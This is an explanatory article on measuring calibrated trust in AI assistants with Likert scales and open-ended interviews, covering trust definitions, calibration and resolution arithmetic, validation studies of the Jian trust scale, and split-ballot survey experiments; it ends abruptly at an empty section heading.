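# Open-ended probing interviews and Likert scales as measures of calibrated trust in AI assistants

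## What calibrated trust is and what measuring it requires

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a person or system is. The idea comes from research on automation in cockpits, factories and control rooms, where designers wanted operators to leave a machine alone when it worked and step in when it did not. Researchers now apply it to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions, summarise documents and write text or code. People who trust an assistant too much pass on its mistakes, while those who trust it too little redo correct work or never use it.

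Researchers usually find out how far people trust an assistant by asking them. The standard tool is the Likert scale, a set of statements that people rate on ordered options, such as from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Survey researchers also use open questions, which people answer in their own words. An interviewer can then ask about the answer just given, which is called probing. Both tools can provide information about trust, but it is less clear whether either can measure calibration, because calibration also depends on how often the assistant is right, which the person answering may not know.

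Suppose a policy analyst uses an AI assistant to summarise reports, answer factual questions and find citations. If a researcher asks how much she trusts it, she might tick 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or say that it is pretty good but you have to watch it. Either answer could be a sincere and fair description of her attitude, but the researcher still would not know whether her trust is too high, too low or about right.

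### Trust, reliance and actual reliability

Much of the work in this field starts from the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and machines. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning they stand to lose something if the agent fails. The agent can be a person or a machine. For the analyst, the goal might be a briefing without errors, and she is vulnerable because her name is on it.

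Many researchers don't define trust. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveys 83 papers with experiments on the subject. Only 22 of them define trust, and they use 11 different definitions. The most common is Lee and See's, which ten papers use. Definitions are even rarer in software engineering. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found 58 recent articles in leading venues with "trust" in the title or abstract, of which three define it.

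How trust is defined affects what a study measures. Vereschak and colleagues find three elements in the definitions they collected: vulnerability, positive expectations, and trust as an attitude. Their example is a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient is vulnerable because the treatment may fail or have severe side effects. If the illness were mild and the treatment harmless, the patient would need only confidence, which is weaker than trust. A patient who expects no good from the treatment and takes it anyway does not trust the doctor either. So a participant who rates an assistant in an online experiment with nothing at stake may be reporting confidence. Low stakes are common in this research. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's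 trust and found no field studies and mostly low personal risk for participants.

Reliance is what a person does with the assistant's output, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, which also depends on other factors. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The ill patient may trust the doctor's advice but lack the money to follow it, or may follow it without trust because there is no other option.

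Actual reliability is the share of an assistant's answers that are correct for a given kind of task. This is narrower than Lee and See's concept of trustworthiness. In their account, people base trust on three kinds of information: how well the system performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Someone might withhold trust from a very accurate assistant because they dislike what its maker does with their data. A measure based on actual reliability would count that person as trusting too little, which seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Wischnewski and colleagues accept the same limit in their survey, which covers only the match between trust and capability. The advantage of using actual reliability is that researchers can check it.

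People can state their trust in an AI assistant by answering questions about it, or show it by acting on what the assistant tells them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call these perceived and demonstrated trust, and point out that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Baltes and colleagues give the example of software developers, many of whom adopt AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study in which students thought aloud and were then interviewed, reports low trust in AI systems but high reliance on them, and the reverse for human experts.

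Trust and reliance are still connected. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher scores on trust scales were more likely to follow the AI's advice and made less use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The connection also depends on which dimension of trust researchers ask about. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separates several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people relied on it.

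Behaviour is therefore a poor substitute for stated trust, though researchers often use it as one. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers measure calibrated trust in largely the same way as appropriate reliance, even though the concepts differ. Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. Researchers often measure both by how often users go along with the AI. Baltes and colleagues object that the acceptance rate alone reflects neither calibration nor resolution. If 80% of an assistant's code suggestions are correct and a developer accepts 80% of all its suggestions, the developer may have caught every bad one or may have been picking at random.

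### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a system's capabilities. The first, calibration, is the correspondence between the two. They draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis, trust on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two match. Trust above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Trust below the line, which they call distrust and others call undertrust, leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

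Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in a system's capability produce only small differences in how much a person trusts it.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust reflects the capabilities of individual functions and modes, and low when it reflects the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. Replacing an assistant's underlying model overnight tests temporal specificity, because users' experience from the day before may no longer apply.

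Resolution and specificity are easy to confuse. A person who can tell a good assistant from a bad one has some resolution, but may still lack specificity, holding a single opinion of each assistant whatever the task. Lacking specificity is a serious problem with assistants because one program does so many different jobs. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts decision support, where the user has to decide case by case how much to use the system, with self-driving cars, where the user decides whether to trust the system as a whole. An assistant that finds citations is decision support. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) connects specificity to the professional duties of lawyers who use AI, because a lawyer can verify in proportion to the task and the tool only by knowing which tasks the tool does well and which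 it does badly.

### The arithmetic of a match

The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to go task by task. For each type of task *d*, let *b*(*d*) be the reliability that the person believes the assistant to have, and *r*(*d*) its actual reliability, both as percentages of correct answers. Then, for *n* types of task:

- gap for one task: *b*(*d*) − *r*(*d*), positive for overtrust and negative for undertrust
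- mean signed gap: the sum of the gaps, divided by *n*
- mean absolute gap: the sum of the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, divided by *n*
- resolution: the relation between *b* and *r* across tasks, for instance the slope of a line that predicts *b* from *r*

A slope of 1 means that belief rises by one point for every one-point increase in actual reliability, and a slope of 0 means that belief does not change with reliability.

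In this hypothetical example, the analyst believes that the assistant is right 80% of the time, whatever she asks.

| Task | Actual reliability | Believed reliability | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 95% | 80% | −15 |
| Factual questions | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Citations | 60% | 80% | +20 |

The mean signed gap is 0, so by that measure alone she is perfectly calibrated. The mean absolute gap, however, is (15 + 5 + 20) / 3, or 13.3 points. Her belief never varies, so the slope is 0 and she has no resolution. In practice, she double-checks summaries that are nearly always fine and pastes in citations, two in five of which are wrong.

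Her colleague believes 82%, 80% and 78% for the same three tasks. His mean signed gap is also 0, and his mean absolute gap is 12 points, hardly better than hers. But he has the tasks in the right order, and his beliefs correlate .97 with the actual figures. A researcher who measured calibration by the correlation would rate him close to perfect. The slope of his beliefs against the actual figures is only .11, which fits Lee and See's description of poor resolution much better, because his beliefs span only 4 points while the actual figures span 35. A third user who puts every figure ten points too low, at 85%, 75% and 50%, has a slope of 1 but undertrusts the assistant on all three tasks.

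Slopes above 1 are also possible. "Trust sensitivity" is the extent to which trust changes as a system's reliability changes. Wischnewski and colleagues quote an earlier study's warning that very sensitive people may overreact to these changes and rely on the system badly as a result.

These averages weight the three jobs equally, which suits a user who does each equally often. If eight in ten of the analyst's requests are for summaries and the rest divide evenly between the other two jobs, the assistant is right 90.5% of the time on her mix of work, and she undertrusts it by more than ten points even though her blanket estimate is still 80%. One could also weight the jobs by how much harm a mistake would do, in which case a false citation in a court filing would dominate the result.

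The same split between calibration and resolution appears when people judge single cases instead of types of task. In the experiment behind *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants gave the probability that a cell was a blast, a kind of immature blood cell. Half of the cells were blasts, so someone who answered 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated but get a resolution score of 0, because those answers give only the overall frequency. Someone whose probabilities completely separated blasts from other cells would get the maximum score, .25. Similarly, a user could know an assistant's overall accuracy exactly and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

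A small gap can also come from luck. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted party can do, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. If the analyst had guessed 60% for citations without looking one up, her gap would be zero but her trust would be unjustified. Conversely, someone who relies on a forged performance report can have good reasons for their trust and still have a large gap. The gap formulas give a lucky guesser and a careful checker the same score, but an interviewer who asks where the 60% came from might be able to tell them apart.

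### Two inputs, in the same units and about the same tasks

Every formula above needs both *b*(*d*) and *r*(*d*), but a trust score supplies at most *b*(*d*). *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, notes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

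Comparing trust directly with reliability requires measuring both in the same units. Nobody can subtract an actual reliability of 85% from a trust score of 5.2 out of 7. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability lie on different underlying scales and cannot be compared directly. Most of the studies they reviewed use a relative measure instead. Researchers give one group a highly reliable system and another group a less reliable one, and call trust calibrated if the first group reports more of it. But if the groups average 5.5 and 4.5, both may be overtrusting or both undertrusting, and the difference between them would be the same. Some studies use correlations, which have the weakness that the analyst's colleague illustrates. Others infer over- and undertrust from how far people's behaviour departs from the ideal, but people also have reasons besides trust for relying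 on a machine.

One fix is to ask for trust in percentages, such as how many of 100 citations a user expects to be correct. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* treats users' estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of their trust. But such an estimate is a belief, and in Lee and See's chain beliefs come before trust. Vereschak and colleagues advise against using perceived trustworthiness as a stand-in for trust, because holding an opinion about someone's competence exposes a person to no risk. A patient may think a surgeon excellent and still not want the operation. *From Process to Evidence* sets trust aside and defines a well-calibrated lawyer as one whose confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do.

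It is uncertain how much the distinction between trust and believed accuracy matters in practice. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions from a system that classifies skin lesions. For each prediction, participants rated their trust in it and its trustworthiness, and estimated its quality. They struggled to distinguish the three. Perhaps trust and believed accuracy coincide for most people, or perhaps participants gave similar answers because they had to answer three similar questions 15 times in a row.

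Measuring *r* also required choices in the same study. Ventura and colleagues, the only ones who knew the correct diagnoses, compared participants' judgments with the system's overall accuracy and with its accuracy on the 15 cases each participant had seen. These two figures can differ considerably, since a single error in 15 cases changes accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

The last requirement is that the measures of belief and actual reliability cover the same tasks. The question "How much do you trust the assistant?" doesn't specify a task, so the analyst may answer with summaries in mind because she asked for one that morning. If a researcher then compares her answer with the assistant's results on a citation test, the gap between them won't show whether her trust is calibrated.

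### Two ways of asking, and four steps to an answer

A Likert scale gives every respondent the same statements and response options, and the researcher averages or sums the ratings. Some studies use a single question, such as the seven-point item in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), "Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?" The result is a number, usually about the system in general. An open question with probes produces text. If the analyst says that she trusts the assistant "for most things", the interviewer can ask which things, and what happened the last time it failed. Her answers may reveal differences between tasks that a general rating omits, but someone then has to turn "most things" into a value of *b*(*d*). Neither method supplies *r*(*d*), which requires checking the assistant's answers.

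Interviews and Likert scales can both be judged by their validity and consistency. Validity is how well a measure captures what researchers want it to capture. Consistency is how closely its results agree across its items or when it is repeated. Psychometricians call this reliability, which can be confused with the reliability of the assistant. Lee and See cite a scale of people's general tendency to trust others, with a consistency of .76 across its items and .56 between two rounds seven months apart, where 1 would be perfect. Low consistency between rounds is harder to interpret for trust in an assistant, because calibrated trust should change when the assistant changes. High consistency does not guarantee validity, because a scale could consistently measure how much people like an assistant's manner rather than how much they trust it.

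Survey researchers often divide the respondent's work into four steps to see where an answer can go wrong. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, in *Background Papers*, a collection that applied cognitive science to surveys, list them as understanding the question, recalling the relevant facts, making a judgment and reporting an answer. Someone asked whether they saw a doctor in the past two weeks may take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before. They may remember two similar visits as one. They may misjudge the date of a visit, and emotionally striking events tend to seem more recent than they were. When reporting, they may leave out a visit that embarrasses them, or wonder whether a telephone call counts and guess what the interviewer wants. People do not always take the steps in order, and some pick an answer before the interviewer has finished the question.

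The analyst goes through the same steps with a harder question. She has to decide what "trust" means and which jobs it covers. She has to recall how the assistant has done, and one invented citation that she had to explain to her boss may come to mind more readily than fifty decent summaries. She has to combine these memories into one judgment, possibly for the first time, and then fit it to a number from 1 to 7. If the question is open-ended, she has to formulate an answer in the last step instead of selecting one. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judges that the cognitive approach still generates useful research but neglects motivational and social sources of error, such as respondents who settle for an answer that is good enough.

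A researcher can sometimes catch these errors in answers about doctor's visits by comparing them with medical records. Tourangeau and colleagues call such comparisons validity checks, and need them because survey researchers generally do not know the true answers to their questions. For calibrated trust, a log of the assistant's answers, marked right or wrong, can provide such a record for *r*(*d*), but no such record exists for what the analyst believes. If she thinks 60% of the citations are correct but takes the question to be about the assistant in general and answers 80%, the researcher will find 20 points of overtrust that came entirely from the question.

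## How Likert trust scales work and what their scores mean

The most widely used scale of trust in AI predates today's assistants. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published a journal version in 2000. The scale has 12 statements about "the system" and goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale. Researchers who study chatbots usually replace "the system" with "the AI" or "the AI assistant".

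### From words to a score

Jian and colleagues developed the statements in their trust scale from a long list of words. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted the list by whether each word had to do with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely the 96 remaining words were related to trust or distrust. Thirty more rated how similar 30 of those words were to each other, in pairs. The researchers then grouped similar words and wrote one statement for each group. "Deception", "lie", "phony", "cheat" and three other words became "The system is deceptive". "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable", so that statement covers much more than the share of answers that are correct.

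Nobody in these experiments rated an actual system. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested testing it by making a system worse and checking whether ratings fell. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction research, note that the developers did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

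People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust and the other seven express trust. To combine them, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 numbers. The policy analyst might fill in the scale like this (the statements are shortened):

| Statement | Her rating | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
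| It is deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| It is underhanded | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of it | 4 | 4 |
| I am wary of it | 5 | 3 |
| It will do harm | 2 | 6 |
| I am confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| It provides security | 4 | 4 |
| It has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| It is dependable | 5 | 5 |
| It is reliable | 5 | 5 |
| I can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| I am familiar with it | 7 | 7 |

The right-hand column adds up to 61, so her score is 61 / 12, or 5.08. She gave a 5 both to being wary of the assistant and to being able to trust it, which fits her remark that it is pretty good but you have to watch it. That combination can't be seen in the average, because someone who gave 4 to both statements and answered the rest as she did would get the same score.

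The last statement is odd, because familiarity with an assistant can lead people to distrust it. If the analyst had rated her familiarity at 2 in her first week and 7 a year later, with her other ratings unchanged, her trust score would have risen by 0.42 points.

### How scores respond to good and bad systems

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, ran the kind of test that Jian and colleagues had asked for. In their first experiment, 270 people in the US each read a short story about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app, or an assistant that recommends phone plans. The system had performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. The phone assistant, for instance, had recommended either a plan the user was happy with or one with poor reception and too little data. Average trust in it was 5.03 in the good version and 3.38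 in the bad one, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. The differences for the car and the medical app were about as large.

A second experiment, with another 270 people, varied integrity instead of performance. The phone assistant either ranked plans by quality or put sponsored ones first without saying so. The average scores were 5.09 and 2.83, respectively.

Twelve statements are too many for a study that measures trust every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short form. They kept the three statements most strongly related to the rest of the scale and to people's intention to use the system, which are about being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. The familiarity statement had the weakest correlation with the total of the others, at .33 to .39, compared with .84 to .91 for "I can trust".

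Two more experiments, with 182 and 180 people, used only the phone assistant. Half of the participants filled in the long form and half the short one.

| What the story varied | Form | Bad assistant | Good assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12 statements | 3.45 | 5.05 |
| Performance | 3 statements | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| Integrity | 12 statements | 3.19 | 4.79 |
| Integrity | 3 statements | 2.92 | 5.30 |

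The short form separated good from bad at least as well as the long one. It did so even for integrity, although none of its statements mentions honesty or motives. A likely reason is that people treat the three statements as one overall verdict. That is convenient, but a low score then doesn't show whether they think the assistant makes mistakes or think it serves someone else. (The story was not a clean test of integrity either, since the user of the dishonest assistant also ended up with a plan that cost too much.)

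Both forms are highly consistent across their items. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄* is roughly

alpha = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

Alpha was .94 to .95 for the long form and .97 for the short one. With 12 items, an alpha of .94 requires an average correlation between items of only about .57. With three items, an alpha of .97 requires about .92, so the three statements are close to being one question asked three times. The repetition makes the answers steadier but adds little information.

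McGrath and colleagues also tested whether trust scores predict intended reliance, which participants reported by rating three statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In the third experiment, the combination of participants' age, education, gender, general tendency to trust people and machines, and the version of the story they had read explained 63% of the variation in these intentions. Adding the short-form trust score raised that to 85%. For the long form, the figures were 54% and 80%.

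These relationships are very strong, but some of their strength probably comes from the method. Participants rated trust and intentions in one sitting, on similar seven-point scales, for an assistant they had only read about. McGrath and colleagues had also chosen the short form's statements partly because they correlated with intentions in the earlier experiments. They call for studies of actual behaviour, since people don't always do what they intend.

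### One score or two

Averaging all 12 statements makes sense if trust and distrust are opposite ends of one attitude. Jian and colleagues thought they were, because their ratings of words for trust and for distrust correlated at about −.95. But that correlation concerns the meaning of words such as "honesty", which is associated with trust about as strongly as it is opposed to distrust. It doesn't show that a person who trusts a system has no distrust of it.

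Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, checked the assumption with 1,485 people in the US. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car, and filled in the scale after each. One system worked properly and the other failed. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the failing one gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown.

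The researchers then used factor analysis, which tests how many underlying attitudes are needed to explain why answers to some statements rise and fall together. A one-factor model fitted badly, with an RMSEA (an index of misfit that should be below .06) of .157. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better. Its RMSEA of .103 was still too high, but it met the usual standards on two other indices. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, well short of −.95. Part of that correlation comes from the contrast between the videos, because a failing system both lowers trust and raises distrust. Based on a rough calculation from the reported effect sizes, the correlation would be about −.5 among people who saw systems of the same quality.

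Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against a single score and would average the seven trust statements and the five distrust statements separately, without reversing any. The analyst would get 5.0 for trust and 2.8 for distrust. They argue that two scores suit general-purpose chatbots in particular. Someone who lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks its scientific references could reasonably score high on both. The researchers consider this the best combination because both attitudes fit what the chatbot can do.

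The two factors may instead come from the wording of the statements. All of the distrust statements are negative and all of the trust statements are positive, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. These errors would make the negative statements correlate with each other even if all 12 statements reflected a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think there are better theoretical grounds for two attitudes. McGrath and colleagues found the same two factors and mention the same alternative, but keep the single average because the 12 items are so consistent. That is not a strong argument, since a scale with two related factors can also have a high alpha. The data from these studies can't show which explanation is right, because the wording and the attitude always changed together.

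Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues developed a newer scale, PT-LLM-8, specifically for language models and tested it with 752 users in the UK (*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*). People rate the model they use most on eight qualities: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. The items are consistent (an alpha of .90) and form a single factor. The scale deliberately measures perceived trustworthiness rather than willingness to rely on the model. It is limited as a measure of calibration against actual reliability, because only the truthfulness rating comes close to measuring whether users think the model's answers are correct. A user who thinks a model is often wrong but protects their data well could give it the same overall score as one who thinks the opposite.

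### Errors that come from the questions

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Scales usually counter this with reverse-scored statements. If someone answers 6 to every statement on the Jian scale, the seven trust statements count as 6 and the five distrust statements count as 2, so the average is 4.33, close to the midpoint of 4. Reverse scoring removes most of the effect but not all of it, because the scale has more trust statements than distrust statements.

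The short form lacks this protection because all three of its statements are positive. The same person would score 6 and look very trusting. Acquiescence would also raise their rating of the intention statements, which are positive too, strengthening the link between trust and intended reliance. Separate scores for trust and distrust have a similar problem, because this person would get 6 on each, a pattern that Scharowski and colleagues interpret as well-placed trust combined with well-placed distrust.

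People also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. Two users may both find an assistant fairly good, but one avoids the ends and ticks 5 for trust and 3 for distrust, while the other likes clear answers and ticks 7 and 1. After reverse-scoring, the first user gets 5 and the second gets 7. Reversed statements can't correct this, because both users are answering consistently.

The scale itself may also push scores up. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version of the Jian scale is skewed toward positive ratings. One possible cause is the order of the statements, because the original puts five negative statements before the first positive one. People who have just denied that an assistant is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may go on to rate it favourably. Shuffling the statements for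 each person spreads such effects across the whole scale. The skew can't be overwhelming, though, since the chatbot that got simple facts wrong averaged only 2.00 for trust in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment.

Many trust scales have people agree or disagree with statements such as "The assistant is accurate". The alternative is an item-specific question, such as "How accurate is the assistant?", with options from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate". Agreeing or disagreeing takes an extra mental step, and disagreement can be ambiguous, because someone who disagrees that an assistant is "fairly accurate" may think it is worse than that or better. In 2010 the survey methodologist Willem Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in experiments and found that item-specific options produced higher-quality data. The Jian scale falls between the two formats. Its options describe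 a degree rather than agreement, but they are the same for all 12 statements, so a person can still answer them all without much thought.

Finally, some statements may make no sense to the person rating them, such as that a program is underhanded or has integrity. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, tested this with three other scales, made for or adapted to robots. They described to participants a robot that guides people through a building during a fire alarm, and added two options to the usual ones: "non-applicable to this robot" and "non-applicable to robots in general". On a set of items about sincerity and ethics, participants marked an average of 34% of the items as not applicable to robots in general, and almost half of the participants marked "principled" this way. On a set about capability and dependability, the average was 7%.

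Some of those who did give a rating had to invent a meaning for the item first. One participant reasoned that robots only follow logic, so whatever they say is honest to them. People who thought robots cannot lie gave high ratings, while those who thought robots have no feelings gave low ones. Others apparently chose the midpoint because they couldn't answer, though a researcher would read that choice as moderate trust. The more often people called an item inapplicable, the more often others chose "neither disagree nor agree" for it.

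In a second experiment with 126 people, about half had the "non-applicable" options and half had to rate everything, but this made no measurable difference to overall scores. For the fire-alarm robot, the average on the sincerity and ethics items was 4.03 in both groups. With only 30 to 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of around half a point. Some people may also have reinterpreted items in ways that raised their scores and others in ways that lowered them, which would leave the average sound but make individual scores unreliable.

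Whether people think an item applies to robots also depends on the situation. Participants marked 4% of the sincerity and ethics items as not applicable to robots in general when a talking humanoid robot broke a promise during a game, compared with 19% for the fire-alarm robot in the same experiment. Chatbots also talk, so their users may find such items easier to answer, but Chita-Tegmark and colleagues did not test chatbots.

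### Why 5 out of 7 is not 71%

The analyst's score of 5 on the 7-point scale can't be reliably converted into a percentage of trust. Dividing 5 by 7 gives about 71%, but the lowest option is 1, so the same method would give 14% for someone with no trust at all. Counting steps from the bottom instead puts a 5 at four steps out of six, or 67%. Neither method is better justified than the other, and both assume that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, which nobody has established.

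A score of 5 on a seven-point scale means that a person feels this way to a fairly high degree, not that they expect five in seven answers to be correct. Even a perfect conversion of the score to a percentage therefore wouldn't show how accurate they expect the assistant to be. The analyst could believe that 95% of the assistant's answers are correct and still tick 5, because the remaining 5% could embarrass her.

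In these experiments, the percentage depends on the questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues' participants also rated the good chatbot on a second seven-point scale, which measures trust in a particular situation. They averaged 5.49 on that scale and 4.57 on the trust statements of the Jian scale. Dividing by 7 would turn these into 78% and 65%, even though the people and the video were the same and the chatbot had made no mistakes. Similarly, the badly performing phone assistant would get 49% on McGrath and colleagues' long form and 38% on their short form. This is probably partly because the long form includes statements that the assistant is deceptive or underhanded, which the short form leaves out. An assistant can recommend a bad plan without being either, and people who disagree with those statements raise its score.

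Researchers can avoid the conversion by asking for a percentage in the first place, as the gap formulas require.

### What differences between scores can show

Likert scales are much better for comparing levels of trust than for measuring absolute levels. If researchers randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant, both groups will contain similar numbers of people who agree with everything or avoid the ends of the scale. A skew toward positive ratings will raise both averages, but if it raises them equally, it doesn't affect the difference between them. Similarly, if one person answers twice and ticks a point too high each time, the two errors cancel out. Habits that stretch or squeeze the range of answers don't cancel out as fully, because someone who only uses 3, 4 and 5 can never show a large change.

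The scales are also quick and cheap to use. Scharowski and colleagues' survey took 11 minutes on average, including two videos, and paying 1,500 people £1.50 each cost £2,250 before any fees. Interviewing that many people would be a major project. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, attributes the popularity of such measures to their availability and ease of use, but warns that altering a validated scale can easily undo the validation. For example, some robot researchers have used the Jian scale with five options instead of seven, so their averages cannot be compared with those from the seven-option version.

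A study of ordinary size can detect only large differences in trust scores. The validation experiments compared success with failure, or true statements with absurd ones. Trust in Scharowski and colleagues' two chatbots differed by 2.57 points. If one chatbot was always right and the other always wrong, and trust rises evenly with accuracy, a ten-percentage-point improvement in accuracy would add about 0.26 points. Individual scores vary so much that an 80% chance of detecting this increase would require about 375 people in each group. Detecting the effect of an update that raises an assistant's accuracy from 85% to 90% would require about four times as many.

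Trust scores that rise after a system improves are sensitive, but not necessarily calibrated. Each of McGrath and colleagues' stories, for example, describes a single recommendation and gives no overall success rate. Either a good or a bad recommendation could come from an assistant that gives good advice 90% of the time, or from one that does so 10% of the time. Readers were right to trust the successful assistant more, but nobody can say whether its score of 5.05 was too high or the unsuccessful assistant's 3.45 too low.

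Someone whose trust score is sensitive to changes in the assistant can end up less well calibrated than someone whose score isn't. Suppose an analyst and her colleague both believe that 80% of an assistant's citations are correct, when the true share is 60%, and an update then raises it to 75%. If the analyst doesn't notice the update and her belief and score stay the same, her overtrust shrinks from 20 points to 5. If her colleague is impressed by the new version and now believes 95% are correct, his trust score will probably go up, and he will still overtrust the assistant by 20 points.

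## How answers differ between open and closed questions

People's answers to a survey question depend partly on whether they get a list of answers to choose from. Survey researchers study this with split-ballot experiments, in which they divide a sample at random, ask one half an open question and the other half a closed question on the same subject, and compare the answers. The two halves should hold much the same views, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the form of the question.

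A split-ballot experiment can show that two forms of a question produce different answers, but usually not which form is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982) describe this limit in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. Opinions and trust, unlike doctor's visits, leave no record against which researchers can check the answers.

### With and without a list

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the best-known of these experiments in 1979, on what people want from work. Interviewers told half of the sample that people look for different things in a job, then asked, "What would you most prefer in a job?" They showed the other half a card with five options and asked "which thing on the list you most prefer in a job". Kalton and Schuman give the results:

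| Option on the card | Closed question | Nearest category of open answers |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Anything else | about 1% | nearly 60% |

Many of the open answers outside the list were about satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%) and pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%). The card had no option for enjoying work, so people who wanted that may have chosen "a feeling of accomplishment" as the closest match. That would explain most of the extra 38 points for accomplishment. It is a less likely explanation for advancement, which people may not have thought of until they saw it on the card.

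The original list of answer choices may have been poor, so Schuman and Presser rebuilt it from the open answers and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of open answers, up from a little over 40%, and the open and closed forms still gave different percentages for the categories they shared.

The form of the question also changed how groups compared. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the later two experiments, better-educated people were less likely to choose job security from the list, while the open answers showed no clear relationship with education. The effect of the question's form did not cancel out in these group comparisons, though analysts often assume it does. For trust scores, comparing randomly assigned users of two assistants is therefore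 safer than comparing, say, graduates with non-graduates.

Other experiments found even larger gaps. Psych Web's *Other Problems with Polls* reports that Schuman and Presser asked about the most important thing for children to prepare them for life. "To think for themselves" was chosen by 61.5% of people when it was on a list, but only 4.6% gave that answer without a list. Some of this gap may come from how researchers sorted the open answers, since a parent who says "common sense" could mean something similar.

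Schuman and Scott (1987) asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The closed version deliberately listed four problems that people rarely mentioned unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Respondents could name a different problem instead, but 60% picked one of the four, compared with 2.4% who named one of them in the open version.

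A closed question distorts answers less when its list of options is well chosen. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters, "What one issue mattered most to you in deciding how you voted for president?" According to Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design*, 58% chose the economy from a list of five issues, and 35% named it without a list. Answers that weren't on the list made up 8% of the closed responses and 43% of the open ones. The economy was well ahead of the other four listed issues in both forms, so a researcher who only needed to know which of the five mattered most could have used either one.

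### Why the answers differ

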